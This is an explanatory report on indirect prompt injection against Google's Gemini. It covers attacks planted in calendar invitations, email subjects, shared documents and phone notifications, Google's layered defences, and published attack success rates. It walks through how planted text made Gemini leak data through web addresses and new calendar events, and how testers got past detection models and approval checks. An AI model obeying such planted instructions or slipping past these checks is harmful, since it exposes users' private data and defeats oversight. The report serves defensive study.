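The email theft needed only one message, with all the instructions in its subject line. When the user asked about recent emails, the instructions made Gemini list ten subjects and leave out the attacker's message. Below the list, Gemini wrote a web address containing the subject of that day's email from a sender the attacker had chosen, and a sentence about opening the address when the user typed "thanks". That sentence was still in the conversation when the user replied, so Gemini followed it and opened the address in the browser. This way of sending out data had the same Android or Google Assistant requirement.

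The request to the server carried the subject of one email and none of its text, although the paper lists the result as "Exfiltration of a User's Emails". A subject line can still be valuable because some services put login codes there, but a code may expire before the user next asks about their inbox. The attacker also has to guess who will write to the user that day, and the extra sentence in Gemini's reply gives an attentive user another warning.

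In some of the study's other 12 scenarios, Gemini insulted the user, opened the windows of a flat and started a Zoom video call. The disinformation scenario comes from Rehberger's work, and the paper argues that phishing and a self-spreading email worm are possible but does not test either.

### Google's response to the study

Google asked the researchers for 90 days to prepare its defences and met them online on 6 March 2025. In a statement for the paper that June, it said it had added approval steps for sensitive actions, better link checks and a filter for malicious instructions. It said it had also tested these changes by rerunning the researchers' prompts with many variations.

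The statement calls the attacks "theoretical", although videos show them working on real accounts. The word may refer to the lack of real victims. In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws, that Google took them "extremely seriously", and that the research had sped up its work on defences.

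According to Wired, Wen disputed one part of the set-up, saying the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the attacks with email subjects or document titles.

Their reply shows that the email theft didn't need an invitation. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair write that a simple invitation was enough to demonstrate every attack, but the paper describes the email theft as starting from an email.

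The reply doesn't resolve the question for the meeting theft, which needed both invitations on the calendar. The paper argues that most people probably keep the default setting, but this helps an attacker only if the default lets strangers' invitations in, which is unclear for personal accounts. The paper's argument about attackers the victim already knows is stronger, because a spouse, boss or former friend could pass the known-sender test without the victim changing anything.

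### A new event as the exit channel

Miggo's attack put its instructions in the description of an invitation, in ordinary language. They took effect when the user asked Gemini about any event on the calendar, for example "am I free on Saturday?" Gemini then did three things:

1. It summarised all the user's meetings on a particular Saturday, including private ones.
2. It created a new calendar event called "free" and put the summary in the event's description.
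3. It told the user "it's a free time slot".

The Hacker News (2026) attributes the findings to Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research. Miggo describes Gemini as an assistant for Google Calendar but doesn't specify when the test took place or whether it used the Gemini app or Gemini in Workspace. The instructions asked for meetings on Saturday 19 July, and 19 July fell on a Saturday in 2025, so the test probably took place around the middle of that year. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the published report on 19 January 2026.

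In the earlier study, Nassi and colleagues had already used an invitation to make Gemini add events to a victim's calendar. They treated this as a way to disrupt someone's schedule, with a negligible effect on privacy. Miggo showed that the added event could also expose private data to another person.

Data can also leak through other places an assistant can write to. The security company Praetorian extracted an assistant's system prompt through form fields in an unrelated system. The Hacker News quotes its warning that if a model can write to a field, log, database entry or file, "each becomes a potential exfiltration channel".

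Blocking external images and suspicious links would not have stopped this theft, because Gemini wrote the data into the calendar without contacting an outside server.

The victim could still find evidence of the attack, because the event called "free" stayed on the calendar with the private summary inside. Gemini's answer might also have been wrong, since it used the attacker's wording whether or not the user had meetings that Saturday. A user who checked the calendar before accepting another appointment might have noticed both.

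### Who could read the new event?

The published instructions didn't make Gemini invite the attacker to the new event, so the attacker could read the event only if they could already see the victim's calendar.

Miggo reports that the attacker could see the event in "many enterprise calendar configurations", which SiliconANGLE changes to "some". Neither names the settings involved. Malwarebytes says the attacker could read the description if the event was visible to others in the organisation or to anyone with the invitation link.

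A colleague could open the "free" event and read the summary only if Google Calendar showed colleagues the full details of the victim's events, rather than just the times when the victim was busy. A stranger outside the company would normally see nothing, unless the victim shared the calendar more widely.

The attack is therefore most useful to a colleague, or to someone who has taken over a colleague's account. That person may already be able to read the victim's ordinary meetings, but the attack also exposes private ones, whose details Calendar lets people hide event by event.

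Suppose a manager has a private event called "Plan to close the Leeds office". Colleagues can see that the manager is busy but not why. Gemini works with the manager's permissions, so it can read the title and copy it into the new event. If the new event has the calendar's usual visibility, colleagues can read the title there. This is why Miggo calls the attack a bypass of Calendar's privacy controls, even though Calendar still hides the original event.

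### Why Google's detection model missed the request

Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but the attack got past it. Miggo says this happened because each instruction resembled a reasonable user request. The wording of a request for a summary of Saturday's meetings doesn't show whether it came from the user, who is entitled to ask, or from the sender of an invitation, who isn't. SiliconANGLE adds that the instructions became dangerous only when Gemini used its tool permissions to carry them out.

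The titles in the earlier study would have been easier to catch because they contained imitation labels, the names of internal commands, and instructions for Gemini to play a role, such as a spy. Miggo's text had fewer of these signs, although it included the name of the Calendar tool for creating events.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could see only that the detector had failed, not how it had evaluated the text. The steps of the request were also odder together than separately, since few people would ask for a summary of their meetings in an event called "free" and then ask to be told that the time was free. A detector that considered all the steps together might have detected this. Miggo recommends security controls that also track where text came from, so that an instruction from an invitation isn't trusted as much as one from the user.

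Google confirmed and addressed the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Neither that article nor Miggo's report describes the change Google made.

### Comparing the attacks

The table separates the two thefts in the first study because they depended on different settings.

| | Meeting theft, Nassi and colleagues | Email theft, Nassi and colleagues | Meeting theft, Miggo |
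|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Two invitation titles | One email subject | One invitation description |
| Trigger | A question about meetings, then "thanks" | A question about emails, then "thanks" | A question about the calendar |
| User interaction | Two ordinary messages | Two ordinary messages | One ordinary message |
| Data reached | Six meeting titles | One email subject | A summary of one day's meetings, including private ones |
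| Exit channel | A page opened in the phone's browser | A page opened in the phone's browser | The description of a new calendar event |
| Dependence on calendar settings | Invitations must reach the calendar | None | The invitation must reach the calendar, and the attacker must be able to see the new event's details |

Miggo's attack needed only one question from the victim, after which Gemini both read the invitation and created the event. Rehberger's earlier tests had needed a second message to get past the block on sensitive tools. The block evidently didn't stop Gemini from creating a calendar event in the version Miggo tested, perhaps because the victim had asked about the calendar and Gemini was already using it.

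The ways of getting data out also suit different attackers. A stranger could have used the browser attacks against someone with an Android phone, because anyone can run a web server. The calendar event mainly suits someone inside the victim's organisation, whatever device the victim uses.

Allowing invitations only from known senders could keep out a stranger's two poisoned titles, but it would do little against Miggo's attack if the sender was a colleague, because Calendar counts colleagues as known. A company could keep a colleague from reading the stolen data by letting employees see only when others are busy, but they would then have to ask what each other's meetings were about.

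## What did Google change in retrieval, rendering and permission to act?

The detection model that missed Miggo's invitation is one of several defences between a planted item and the user's data. In June 2025, Google described the defences for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app as layers that cover each stage of a request, from the retrieved text to the finished reply.

### One document's path through Gemini

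Suppose an outsider shares a document called "Travel budget" with an employee. Below some believable figures, it contains instructions for Gemini to find an email about salaries and put its text in the address of an image. The employee later asks Gemini in Drive how much is left in the travel budget, and the search returns the outsider's document along with two from the finance department.

Classifiers check the document first. These are models that Google trained to recognise malicious instructions in emails and files. Google built them from a catalogue of attacks compiled with outside researchers through its vulnerability reward programme (VRP), which pays for security reports. It was still rolling them out in June 2025. If the classifiers flag every item, Gemini doesn't answer. If they flag only some, Gemini leaves those out and answers from the rest, which here would be the finance department's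 two documents.

Dropping the document this early blocks every exit channel, because Gemini never acts on the instructions. But the classifiers have to recognise an attack from its text, which can be as ordinary as the text of Miggo's invitation. They might also mistake a security team's report for an attack because it quotes one, and Gemini would then leave the report out of its answer.

If the classifiers miss the document, Google surrounds its text in the context window with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Google calls this technique "security thought reinforcement". In Google's diagram, this step can still block a reply after the classifiers have let everything through. But like any label around retrieved text, the reminders don't guarantee that the model will comply.

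If the reminders fail too, Google's training of the Gemini 2.5 models may still lead the model to ignore the document. Unlike classifiers, which protect only the products that have them, training should help any product that runs on the model.

If Gemini obeys the document's instructions, it finds the salary email and adds an image to its reply, with the email's text in the image's address. A sanitiser, a program that disables risky parts of a reply, then stops Gemini from displaying images with external addresses, so the employee's browser never contacts the outsider's server.

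Google replaces links that Safe Browsing rates as unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed", though links to new domains may get through. Neither measure deals with plain text, so neither would remove a false password warning and phone number like the ones in Figueroa's email demonstration.

The document's instructions might call for an action instead of an image. Gemini requests the user's confirmation for some actions. In Google's example, a user tells the Gemini app to delete all of Saturday's events, and it lists three events and waits for approval. Google wrote that risky operations "may trigger" such a request, so users can't count on getting one. Google also has to decide in advance which operations are risky. Creating an event looks harmless, but Miggo used it to leak a day's meetings. Even when Gemini requests confirmation, this only helps if the user reads the details before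 agreeing.

Finally, the employee may see one of two notices, according to Google's help page for administrators. "A security risk was identified and blocked" appears when every item is suspicious or the conversation contains an attempted injection. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" appears when only some items are suspicious. An employee who sees the second notice can tell that the answer may be incomplete, but not which file Gemini left out. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes similar warnings in the Gemini app.

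A notice appears only when Google's defences detect something, so a successful theft produces none. Google also advises Workspace users to be careful with shared files from unknown senders, but this doesn't help when an employee hasn't noticed the file.

### The June 2025 claim about images

In the same 13 June 2025 post, Google wrote that blocking external images made EchoLeak's method of theft "not applicable to Gemini". Noma had reported image-based theft from a Google product eight days earlier, or 38 days earlier if the May date for its report is correct.

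Google's post doesn't conflict with Noma's report, because the post covered Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app, whereas Noma's attack worked on Vertex AI Search and Agentspace. The post's writers may not have known about the report, which Google acknowledged only in August.

Tenable's tests of the Gemini app support Google's claim about images, as image rendering no longer worked "the way it once did". The claim didn't cover data theft in general, and Tenable's browsing attack still worked on 13 June.

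Google's post also doesn't make clear what counts as an "external" image or how the sanitiser treats addresses on Google's own domains, which the 2023 attack on Bard used.

An Agentspace customer who skimmed the post could have concluded that data theft through images wasn't a concern, even though the company's assistant was still vulnerable to it.

### The repair after GeminiJack

Google has published much less about how it fixed the enterprise product. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google reworked the way both affected products, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, connect to the systems that index and retrieve data for them. It also completely separated the two products, and Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or RAG capabilities as Gemini Enterprise.

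Google did not disclose the technical details of its fix. Sasi Levi of Noma told SC Media that Noma didn't know what Google had changed, and that the changes might have been, for example, cleaning the content, changing the parsing rules or restructuring the RAG pipeline. Yet according to Noma's report, as quoted by SC Media, the fix addresses "the core issue of instruction/content confusion". Noma could have confirmed that its own attack had stopped working, but without the details it had little basis for saying that Gemini Enterprise would also resist instructions written in a different way.

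The reference to indexing is also hard to interpret, because according to Google's instructions from July 2025, before the repair, Agentspace searched Drive directly, without copying files into the Vertex AI Search index. The press accounts don't explain what Google changed for Drive files.

The separation makes a flaw in one product's retrieval less likely to affect the other. It doesn't show how either product now treats instructions in an outsider's document. Customers couldn't learn this from Google Cloud's release notes either, because the entries for July to December 2025 don't mention the repair.

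### Rules for tools, links and sequences of tools

Google's April 2026 post, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), gives a fuller account of its defences for Gemini in Workspace. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and describes a repeating process for finding new attacks and updating the defences against them.

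Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools that generate and vary them, VRP reports and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. A system called Simula then writes variants of the attack. Google retrains its detection models on some variants and tests them on others, so that a model can't pass just by memorising its training examples.

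Gavish reports that this process increased synthetic data generation by 75%. This means Google can produce more test material, but the figure doesn't measure how many more attacks it stops. To measure a defence, Google runs simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off.

Retraining takes time, so Google also has defences it can change quickly. A central policy engine holds rules about which tools Gemini may call, which tools it may use one after another, and how to sanitise web addresses. Staff can update these rules by editing a configuration. One quick fix is a regular expression, a pattern that matches particular strings of text. If a new attack always contained the same odd phrase, Google could block that phrase while it retrained the detectors. An attacker who reworded the phrase would get past the quick fix, but perhaps not past the retrained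 detectors.

The rules about sequences address a problem that checks on single tools miss. Reading an email and opening a web page are each normal, but doing one after the other can leak data if the page's address is unfamiliar and contains the email's text. A rule could require the user's approval before opening a page whenever the previous step had brought in text from outside. This example is hypothetical, since Google hasn't published the actual rules.

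Such a rule would also have to stay in force across messages. If it reset with each message, attackers could get around it by delaying the second step, as they did when Gemini's earlier block lasted only one turn.

### How fixed rules and learned detectors fail

The image sanitiser and the policy engine apply fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same result. The classifiers are trained on past examples to estimate whether a text is malicious.

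Google's image blocking relies on fixed rules, which fail when an attacker finds a case their author didn't anticipate. Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks* reports that attackers could get around the sanitiser through "linkification quirks and open redirects" and again take Workspace data through image loads, without a click. Linkification is when software automatically turns text that resembles a web address into a working link. An open redirect is a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address they supply.

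The entry is one line in a risk table, which is weaker evidence than a published demonstration. But the failure is plausible because the attacks on Bard and Superhuman Mail also sent data through domains the applications trusted. Until someone corrects a rule like this, the same attack should work every time.

A learned detector fails when an attack looks harmless, as Miggo's calendar requests did. AI Fire's *Hackers found a new way to trick Gemini through WhatsApp* describes a later example from SafeBreach, the company of Or Yair, who co-wrote the invitation study. Gemini on Android reads incoming notifications, so an attacker could put instructions in a WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or text message. The researchers got past Google's guardrails by making those instructions look like part of the user's own conversation with Gemini.

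OffSeq's *Prompt attacks on the Gemini AI-assistant and Google Workspace with Gemini*, a summary of a post by the security company Kaspersky, also reports that commands in invitations and text messages bypassed Gemini's layered filters. It advises users to restrict Gemini's access rather than rely on detecting attacks. They can remove its access to calendars and notifications, or disable the Utilities app on Android, which opened the attacker's web page in the invitation study. With that app disabled, the page wouldn't open automatically even if the filters missed the instructions.

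Google needs both detectors and fixed rules. A detector may recognise a new wording that no one has written a rule for, and a fixed rule can still stop the data from leaving if the detector misses the attack. Neither helps against an attack like Miggo's, which looked ordinary and used an exit channel that no rule covered.

### Limiting what an automated flow can reach

Gemini can now also run without a user asking a question each time. Workspace Studio lets employees build "flows", automated tasks that Gemini carries out across Google's office applications. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes the defences Google had built into Workspace Studio by August 2026.

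One check in Studio compares a flow's original instructions with the material it fetches and the output it produces. If fetched content seems to have pulled the flow away from its task, Studio stops the flow. Because the check covers the whole run, it could catch a series of steps that each seem reasonable alone, but it still depends on a model's judgement.

Studio also gives each flow its own credentials, with only the permissions its task requires. A flow that sends emails through Gmail can't open Drive or Chat, even though the employee who owns it can. This limits the confused deputy problem described earlier, because an attacker who takes control of the flow no longer gets everything the employee can read. The attacker could still reach the employee's whole mailbox and use the flow to email the data out.

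To cover that gap, administrators can make a flow wait for its owner's approval before it sends anything outside the company. The approval wouldn't help against an attacker inside the company, such as a colleague who plants instructions to send the result to an address within the company.

Quinney also describes rules that stop Gemini from using chosen Drive files. If an administrator blocks files labelled "Financial", a flow can't use them to write anything, even when the employee who owns the flow can open them. The rule works even when an attack goes unrecognised, but it protects only labelled files and also stops Gemini from answering legitimate questions about them.

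### Which outside documents can Gemini Enterprise search?

On 30 March 2026, Google Cloud added a preview setting to Gemini Enterprise called "Include cross-domain documents". When it is on, users can search and open Drive documents from outside their organisation, according to Google's *Manage web app features*. Google's *Create an app* describes it as an optional checkbox for administrators setting up a search application.

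Judging by the checkbox, Gemini Enterprise now apparently excludes outsiders' Drive documents from its searches unless an administrator chooses to include them. If so, the simplest version of GeminiJack, a Google Doc shared by a stranger, would fail under the default setting because Gemini Enterprise wouldn't retrieve the document. However, Google presents the option as a way to search more documents and doesn't connect it with Noma's report. It shouldn't be taken for the GeminiJack repair, which was finished by November 2025.

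The setting applies only to Drive, so an outsider could still send an email or an invitation to a company that has connected Gmail or Calendar. Instructions added to a company's own document also remain searchable. Companies that work closely with clients or suppliers have good reason to turn the setting on.

Google's July 2025 instructions already included the option to limit a search to chosen shared drives and folders, so it existed while GeminiJack still worked.

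### What Gemini Enterprise screens

Since September 2025, customers have been able to add a screening service called Model Armor to Gemini Enterprise. It costs nothing extra, but an administrator has to turn it on, according to Google's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. If the service is unavailable, the administrator's settings determine whether Gemini Enterprise blocks all requests or lets them through unscreened.

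Model Armor checks what the user types and what the assistant replies. Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* says Model Armor screens files only when the user uploads them directly. In GeminiJack, the malicious text came from a document the search retrieved, so a check on the employee's question would have found nothing wrong.

The check on the reply was more likely to work. For example, if an administrator has set Model Armor to look for credit card numbers, Gemini Enterprise blocks any reply that contains one, though scrambled numbers might still get through. Model Armor also doesn't screen custom agents that a company has built outside the Gemini Enterprise app.

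On 31 August 2026, Google added a related control that lets administrators attach a content policy to a data source, such as Drive. The policy inspects what Gemini Enterprise retrieves from that source and blocks or masks sensitive details. If it removes card numbers before Gemini reads a file, planted instructions can't make Gemini leak them. A policy is more likely to miss a plan to close an office, because the plan is written in ordinary sentences and lacks the recognisable format of a card number.

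Another control, from 7 July 2026, limits the internet domains that a company's data sources may connect to. It wouldn't have stopped GeminiJack's image request, because that came from the employee's browser, not a data source.

### More actions, and a check on each one

While adding these controls, Google gave Gemini Enterprise more ways to act. By the end of July 2025 it could send emails and create calendar events. Google Cloud now lists actions for Drive too, including copying files, moving them to the trash and sharing them. Sharing could give an outsider a whole file in one action.

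An administrator chooses which actions the assistant may take in each data source and can leave out file sharing. Since 17 November 2025, each user has also had to click "Enable Actions" and authorise the source before the assistant can act there. This protects people who never enable actions. A user who does enable them for Drive has agreed to let the assistant work there, but that doesn't show that they wanted it to share a particular file with a particular person.

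Google has made such actions easier to investigate. Google Cloud added logs of users' questions and the assistant's replies in February 2026. In August it added traces that follow a request from the user's prompt to each connected service. Together these could provide much of the record an investigator would need after an attack like GeminiJack. However, the traces include the text of prompts and replies only if the company's settings allow it.

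Google offers a check on individual actions in a different product, the Agent Platform that developers use to build their own agents. Google's *Semantic governance overview* describes how it works:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, such as sending an email.
2. A gateway intercepts the proposal before the agent can carry it out.
3. A policy engine compares it with the user's request, the conversation so far and rules that the company has written in plain English.
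4. If the proposal doesn't fit the request or breaks a rule, the engine removes it and returns an explanation.

If the user asked for a summary of their calendar and planted text made the model propose sending an email, the engine would reject the email. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian, a professor there, and Lillian Tsai. Although the title refers to Gemini Enterprise, the note places the engine in the Agent Platform, not in the assistant that employees use.

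This approach is promising because it checks whether an action fits what the user wanted. Miggo's attack showed that wording alone can't reveal this. In an attack like GeminiJack, the check might reject a search for salaries after a question about budgets. It wouldn't catch the image, because an image in a reply isn't a tool call.

The check is also only as precise as the user's request. In one of Google's examples, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", and an attacker then sends an email telling the agent to forward all incoming mail. The engine uses a language model to decide, and it might approve because forwarding could count as processing. A written rule against sending email outside the company would give the engine a clearer basis for refusing.

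## How much do these defences stop?

Each of Google's defences can fail. Researchers measure how often by attacking a model or product many times and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. If an assistant reads a planted email in 500 test conversations and sends out private data in 100 of them, the rate is 20%.

In most such tests, the planted text always reaches the model. The rate therefore covers only two of the four conditions for a theft, which are that the model obeys the text and that an exit channel is open, and the testers have left that channel open themselves. It doesn't measure how often a stranger's file would reach a real account or match a real question.

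A low rate can also mean that the assistant has become less useful. An assistant that refused to read email would resist every attack sent by email. Testers therefore also measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, combine the two figures:

risk = attack success rate ÷ share of tasks completed while under attack

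Suppose one defence lets 4% of attacks succeed while the assistant completes 80% of its tasks. Dividing 4% by 80% gives a risk of 5%, or five successful attacks for every 100 completed tasks. A stricter defence that lets only 2% of attacks succeed but cuts completed tasks to 20% has a risk of 10%, so it is worse by this measure.

The result also depends on whether testers adapt their attacks. A fixed attack is text written without the defence in mind. To adapt it, testers run it against the defended assistant, change the wording and keep the changes that help. An outsider could do much the same by opening a Google account and trying attacks on it.

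### Google DeepMind's baseline

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published its own measurements in May 2025. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a simulated email task:

1. An invented conversation of up to ten turns includes a private detail, such as the user's passport number.
2. The user asks Gemini to summarise their last email.
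3. Gemini retrieves an email containing the attacker's instructions.
4. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls the function for sending email with the attacker's address and the correct passport number.

In a second task, the attacker shared a calendar event with the user and tried to make Gemini copy the passport number into the event's description. Miggo's attack later extracted data in a similar way.

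Three automated attacks generated the instructions. One used one model to suggest wordings and another to criticise them. Another added random tokens to a plain request and kept those that made the theft more likely. The third, TAP, tried many variants and continued from the ones that brought Gemini closest to the desired function call. A single text then had to work in 500 new conversations, each with a different passport number.

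Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, TAP's best text succeeded in 99.8% of the email tests and all of the calendar tests. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

### What adaptation did to the defences

The team then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar task. They first tested each defence with texts optimised against the undefended model, then had the attackers optimise new ones against that defence. For six of these defences, the table shows the highest success rate that any of the three attackers reached.

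| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes prompt injection to Gemini, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts marks throughout the retrieved text and tells Gemini not to obey anything between them | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
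| Retrieved data classifier | Asks another model whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the retrieved text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response makes sense given only the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Some defences were much weaker against adapted attacks than against fixed ones. With spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against the pair of models 18% of the time, and the adapted attack succeeded 82.4% of the time.

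In eight of the 24 pairings of a defence with an attacker, the adapted text did worse than the fixed one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacking software a poor signal for improving its text, even though the model remains vulnerable to other wordings. A real attacker can use whichever text works, so 68.2% is a better measure of the retrieved data classifier's weakness than 14.8%.

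The most successful defence kept the attacker's text away from the judging model, which compared only the user's request with Gemini's response. The later check in Google's Agent Platform similarly compares a proposed action with what the user wanted. Copying a passport number into a calendar event makes little sense as a response to a request for a summary, however persuasive the event's description is.

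These low rates come from a simple test in which the attacker needed just one extra function call. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers are probably too closely tailored to that test and may be less effective against attacks that take several steps. The warning also interferes with legitimate requests, such as a user asking Gemini to send their passport number to a travel agent.

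### Training against known attacks

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added successful attacks to the training data, paired with responses that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. Across the three attackers and two tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5. The random-token attack's success rate fell to 4.2% in the email task and zero in the calendar task.

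An attacker would choose the best method, though, and TAP still succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests and 94.6% of the calendar tests. The training data included the email function but not the calendar one, which may explain part of the difference.

The team also collected 1,799 prompts containing texts optimised against Gemini 2.0. These fixed attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adapted attacks.

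Combining defences helped more than training alone. With the warning added, TAP's success rate in the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Google DeepMind reported that the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability.

All these figures come from models that Google has since replaced, tested without the classifiers, sanitisers and confirmations that surround Gemini in its products. They are useful mainly for interpreting newer results. A success rate means little unless the testers adapted their attacks to the defences, and an average can hide one attack method that nearly always works.

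### Figures for newer Gemini models

Google has disclosed less about its later models. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four AI companies had published by the end of spring 2026, and found that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant but gave no number. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its Claude Opus 4.8 model in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connected services. The companies tested different things, so these numbers can't be ranked.

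Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the Carbon version on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers another version. Its section on adversarial robustness is about jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model, so it doesn't show how Gemini treats a malicious document.

Two independent tests from 2026 cover Gemini 3 models, but neither includes Gemini 4. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran five models inside the OpenClaw agent on a real virtual machine with a test Gmail account. Its 169 attacks had five goals, one of which was to send an outsider a summary of the user's recent emails.

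Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall success rate of the five, at 29.6%, or 50 of the 169 attacks. The results for emails and documents on the machine are the most relevant here:

| Model in OpenClaw | Emails | Local documents | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 16.6% |
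| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |

These rates come from prepared templates, not attacks adapted to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If ten differently worded emails each had an independent 12% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 72%.

A company still can't use these figures to estimate how often an attack would work on Gemini in Workspace, because OpenClaw has different tools and lacks Google's own filters and confirmations. OpenClaw's design also affected the results. Every attack through a group chat succeeded on every model because OpenClaw labelled group members' messages as coming from the user.

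The other test, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), covered 19 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working as agents that could run commands on a computer. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average depended on how successes were counted. It was 19.6% when an AI judge read the record of each run and 15.4% when programs checked for evidence such as altered files.

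Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a set of cases where attacks had often worked. Adding safety instructions to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but affected the agents' ordinary work unevenly. Classifiers made for chat safety reduced the success rate only to about 44%. Google DeepMind had also found that a well-placed warning did more than most of the classifiers it tested, but neither study suggests that a warning is enough on its own.

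Measured success rates depend heavily on how attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models in a public competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an older model, did worst, with 8.5% of attempts on it succeeding. This figure isn't directly comparable with TAP's 94.6% on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the competition counted every failed draft, while Google DeepMind reported how often its single best text worked. The competitors also had to keep the attack out of the model's final reply.

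The best evidence for Workspace itself would come from Google's own tests with each defence on and off, because they measure the product that people use. Gavish described those tests in an April 2026 post but gave no attack success rates, with or without the defences, for Gmail, Docs or any other application. Gavish also reports, without figures, that training reduced successful attacks without harming routine work, and does not say whether Google adapts the simulated attacks to each new defence.

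### Phone notifications after the earlier repairs

SafeBreach's attack through phone notifications gives a better idea of how Google's repairs held up in a live product. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes the company's tests on Gemini's voice assistant on Android. SafeBreach reported its findings to Google on 17 August 2025, after Google had repaired the flaws from the invitation study, in which Gemini carried out a planted action after the user typed "thanks".

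Gemini now refused whenever the researcher used the old method of planting an instruction to open a smart window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks". But it did open the window if it had first asked the user whether to do so and the user had answered "yes". SafeBreach concluded that the new check tested whether the user's reply fitted Gemini's last message.

The researcher got past the check by making Gemini ask two questions at once. One requested permission for the attacker's action, either in a language the user didn't understand or in link text that the assistant didn't read aloud. The other was a harmless question in English. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check apparently treated it as permission for the attacker's action.

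SafeBreach used this method to open windows, save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. It also made a phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. None of the demonstrations sent the user's files or emails to an outsider.

One of Google's newer defences might have made such a theft harder. Gemini refused to open addresses that Safe Browsing didn't recognise as safe, and seemed to refuse even safe ones with added parameters, where attackers often put stolen text. But it followed a redirect from a trusted domain to Zoom without asking the user. The researcher simulated that redirect by pointing SafeBreach's own domain at a local server on the test phone.

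On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach didn't publish the attacks until 3 June 2026, so they don't show that Gemini was still vulnerable that summer.

SafeBreach didn't test shared files, and part of the method depends on voice. Someone typing in the Gemini panel beside a document could see the link and the foreign-language question. A voice assistant also opens the microphone after asking a question, which encourages the user to answer quickly.

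The weakness in the approval check could still matter for files. The check relied on what Gemini had just written, which text planted in a document can influence just as a notification can. If Gemini in Workspace used the same kind of check, an attacker might disguise the request for permission as part of a long summary. Whether this would work depends on how Gemini in Workspace asks for approval, which SafeBreach's tests can't show.

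The finding also shows that protecting Gemini against attacks through one source of text may not protect it against attacks through others. Google had hardened Gemini against attacks through invitations, but an attacker could still steer it through a different source with a new approach. A test of how well the current defences stop attacks through shared files would have to use shared files and adapt the attacks to those defences.

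### Restricting what planted text can cause

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limits what can happen next. Shi and colleagues recommend combining training with such designs, including CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

Zhao and colleagues tested one such design on OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter first checks incoming text for known signs of malicious instructions. The more important part is a gate that checks each proposed tool call. Google's Agent Platform has a similar gate, but this one uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It examines the tool, the details of the call and earlier events in the session, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval.

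The model can't override the gate's rules. If the rules require approval for emails to outsiders, the gate holds the email for approval even when planted text has led the model to act as if the user already agreed.

The defence cut the attack success rate on this model from 27.2% to zero. Attacks held for approval count as stopped, on the assumption that the person wouldn't approve them. The researchers also wrote seven rules to suit the resources in their test, including a cryptocurrency wallet and firewall settings. They caution against treating the result as proof of general protection.

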